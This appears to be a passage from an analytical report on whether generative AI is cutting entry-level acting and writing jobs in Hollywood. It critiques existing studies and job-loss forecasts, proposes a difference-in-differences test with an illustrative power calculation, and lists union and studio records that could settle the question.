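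Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, compared film, music, publishing and broadcasting with the rest of the economy. Employment in those industries fell 6.0% between late 2022 and late 2024, while it rose 3.9% elsewhere. The two groups had followed parallel trends until then, which makes the comparison more credible. But it doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of the streaming slump and the strikes, which happened in the same period. Palmedo and colleagues say they have not shown that AI was the cause.

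The study's results by age are more relevant to newcomers. In places with more job adverts for AI skills, fewer people aged 22 to 24 worked in these industries, and the link grew stronger after 2022. But the study counted only people who stayed with an employer for a whole quarter, so it missed day players and most short writing jobs.

Politano points out that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing. AI could cause that pattern, but so could audiences moving from television to social media. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, by Makridis, makes a finer comparison, between artistic occupations more and less exposed to language models. It found no clear early fall in earnings, and its employment results were uncertain.

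Some estimates are much weaker evidence. TV Technology's *Broadcast Employment Hard Hit by AI* reports a company's finding that broadcasting lost 36.2% of its jobs between May 2022 and May 2024. That period began six months before ChatGPT appeared and included the 2023 writers' and actors' strikes, so the figure can't measure AI's effect.

### Forecasts of jobs lost

CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), the best-known forecast, predicted that AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. That total included 118,500 jobs in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of the jobs in that industry. CVL asked 300 executives and managers in late 2023 what they expected over the next three years, and combined their answers with estimates of which occupations AI could affect.

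The Los Angeles Times (2024) explains that a job counts as "disrupted" if AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant number of its tasks, so a disrupted job is not necessarily lost. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, later repeated the figure as jobs "impacted or replaced", which sounds closer to a count of job losses.

The sample was also small. If the 300 people were spread evenly over the survey's six industries, there would be 50 per industry, enough to measure an opinion to within about 14 percentage points. Groups with an interest in drawing attention to the threat, including the Animation Guild, commissioned the work. The film and television jobs that the executives thought most at risk were largely in sound and visual effects, so the total is a poor guide to openings for actors and writers. CVL warned that entry-level jobs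 would be the most vulnerable but did not estimate how many would be lost.

The film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs in the four years to 2026, but this doesn't confirm the forecast. Many of those jobs were lost before the executives answered the survey, and streaming cuts and strikes explain much of the loss. A fair check would count the jobs whose tasks AI had changed, and nobody appears to have done that.

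Other consultants measure AI's potential effect on budgets or tasks. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* suggests that AI could affect about 20% of spending on original content within five years, but a studio could spend the savings on more productions. Roland Berger's *Wider roles more strategic tasks* estimates, task by task, that AI could automate 6.8% of a development producer's role and ordinary office software 9.9%. Such an estimate is easier to check than executives' predictions, but knowing what software could do doesn't tell us whom a studio will hire.

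### A comparison that could isolate AI

A better test would use what economists call difference-in-differences, comparing newcomers in entry jobs that AI can already do with newcomers in jobs it can't. One such study of online freelancers, described by Brookings, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after new AI tools appeared in 2022. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* applies a similar method to an art-sharing site. After an AI image generator launched, illustrators posted less, while comic artists, who need a consistent style from one picture to the next, were less affected.

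For Hollywood, the test would have six steps:

1. **Choose the jobs.** The exposed group would be voice work, dubbing, crowds and commercials. The comparison group would be guest and supporting parts in live-action series.
2. **Date the tools separately for each job.** For commercials, a researcher could compare the year before July 2025 with the year after. Voice work is harder, because the tools arrived just before the strikes.
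3. **Count the newcomers.** Payroll records are better than credits here, because productions rarely credit extras.
4. **Compare the changes.** A general slump should reduce both groups by a similar proportion. Any extra fall in the exposed group is the estimate of AI's effect.
5. **Repeat the test on earlier years.** Between 2017 and 2019, for instance, the estimated effect should be close to zero.
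6. **Split the results by union contract.** Signatories have to pay or bargain when they use synthetic performers, so AI should take more work from newcomers on non-signatory productions. Commercials are a good place to start, because union terms for synthetic performers have applied there since 2025.

The test assumes that without AI, the number of newcomers in both groups would have changed by the same proportion. This could easily be wrong, because advertisers are moving money from television to cheaper online formats, which could reduce acting work in commercials even without AI, while California's tax credits are supporting drama. Both changes would make AI look more harmful than it is.

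People can also move between the groups. A beginner who can't find voice work may take a guest part instead, which would count as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. If AI starts to replace guest parts too, the test will underestimate the damage.

Comparing companies that signed the union contract with those that didn't can also be misleading. A producer who plans to use synthetic performers may decide not to sign, and the lost jobs would then be counted among the signatories. Researchers could avoid this by grouping companies by whether they had signed before the tools arrived.

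### How large an effect the test could detect

Suppose the counts came out as follows. All of them are invented.

| Newcomers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Less exposed jobs | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |

The exposed group kept 80% of its newcomers, compared with 95% in the other group. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives 0.84, a relative fall of 16%.

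Some of that could be chance. With about 1,000 newcomers in each of the four counts, the standard error of the difference in logarithms is √(4/1000), or 0.063. The true fall could therefore be between about 5% and 26%. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it were about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.177, which is a relative fall of about 16%. If the true effect were 9%, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found for junior employment at firms adopting AI, they would detect it only about one time in three.

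The required fall is larger in practice because productions hire newcomers in groups. If a studio cancels a hospital drama, all the newcomers cast as patients and nurses lose their parts. Suppose each count of 1,000 newcomers came from 200 productions that hired five each. Chance variation then comes mainly from how many productions go ahead, so the standard error is closer to √(4/200), or 0.141, and the test would need a relative fall of about 33%.

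Researchers could remove some of this variation by comparing jobs within the same production, such as extras and guest actors on one series, because a cancellation affects both. Without that comparison, they would need far more data to detect a 9% fall: about 3,500 newcomers per count if productions hired them independently, and about 17,600 if productions hired them in groups of five. Comparing signatories with non-signatories doubles the number of counts and makes the result less certain still, so a sample of a few hundred productions won't be enough.

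### Signs to watch until 2030

| Sign | Points to AI | Points to general contraction | Points to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry jobs and newcomer share | Jobs recover, share stays low | Jobs stay low, share holds | Both return to late-2010s levels |
| More and less exposed jobs | Exposed jobs fall further | Both fall alike | Both rise |
| Signatory and non-signatory productions | Newcomers lose more on non-signatory ones | Both lose alike | Both gain |
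| Human speaking parts per episode | Fewer in similar shows | Steady, with fewer episodes | Steady, with more episodes |
| Assistants per writers' room | Fewer in rooms of the same size | Steady, with fewer rooms | Steady, with more rooms |

The data would be hardest to interpret if total jobs recovered but newcomers' share of them did not. That would rule out a general shortage of work but leave explanations besides AI. Studios might have become more cautious about hiring newcomers, or experienced actors who lost work in the slump might be taking one-line parts that beginners used to get. If newcomers are missing mainly from commercials, crowds and voice work, AI is the better explanation. If they are doing equally badly in guest parts, which AI can't yet fill cheaply, caution or competition from veterans is more likely. Competition from veterans should also ease after a few good years.

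FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 California had awarded tax credits to 147 projects under its expanded programme, and that each has 180 days from approval to start filming. If the credits are working, filming should pick up by early 2027. But *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) reports that the credits had only softened the decline, and that production spending was falling internationally too.

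### Records that could answer the question

Anyone could now calculate the newcomer share for films from the public tables released with *On-Screen Inertia* (2026), a study of race and gender in Hollywood casting. The tables list individual film roles from 1900 to 2024, which would provide a baseline from before synthetic performers. But they leave out television and the years after 2024, which matter most for measuring AI's effect.

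The more useful records belong to unions and companies:

- **SAG-AFTRA** could publish how many people earn union pay for the first time each year, by type of job and contract. It could also report how many notices it receives about synthetic performers.
- **The WGA** could publish the number of first-time staff writers and new members.
- **Studios and payroll companies** know how many extras, day players and writers' assistants each production hires, including on some non-union work.
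- **Casting platforms** could count adverts by role, pay and union status, and show how many accept people without credits. Their listings also cover small productions that never reach union records.

Yearly totals would be enough for most of these measures, so nobody would have to release names or individual pay. To account for hiring in batches, researchers would also need counts for each production, with the titles removed.
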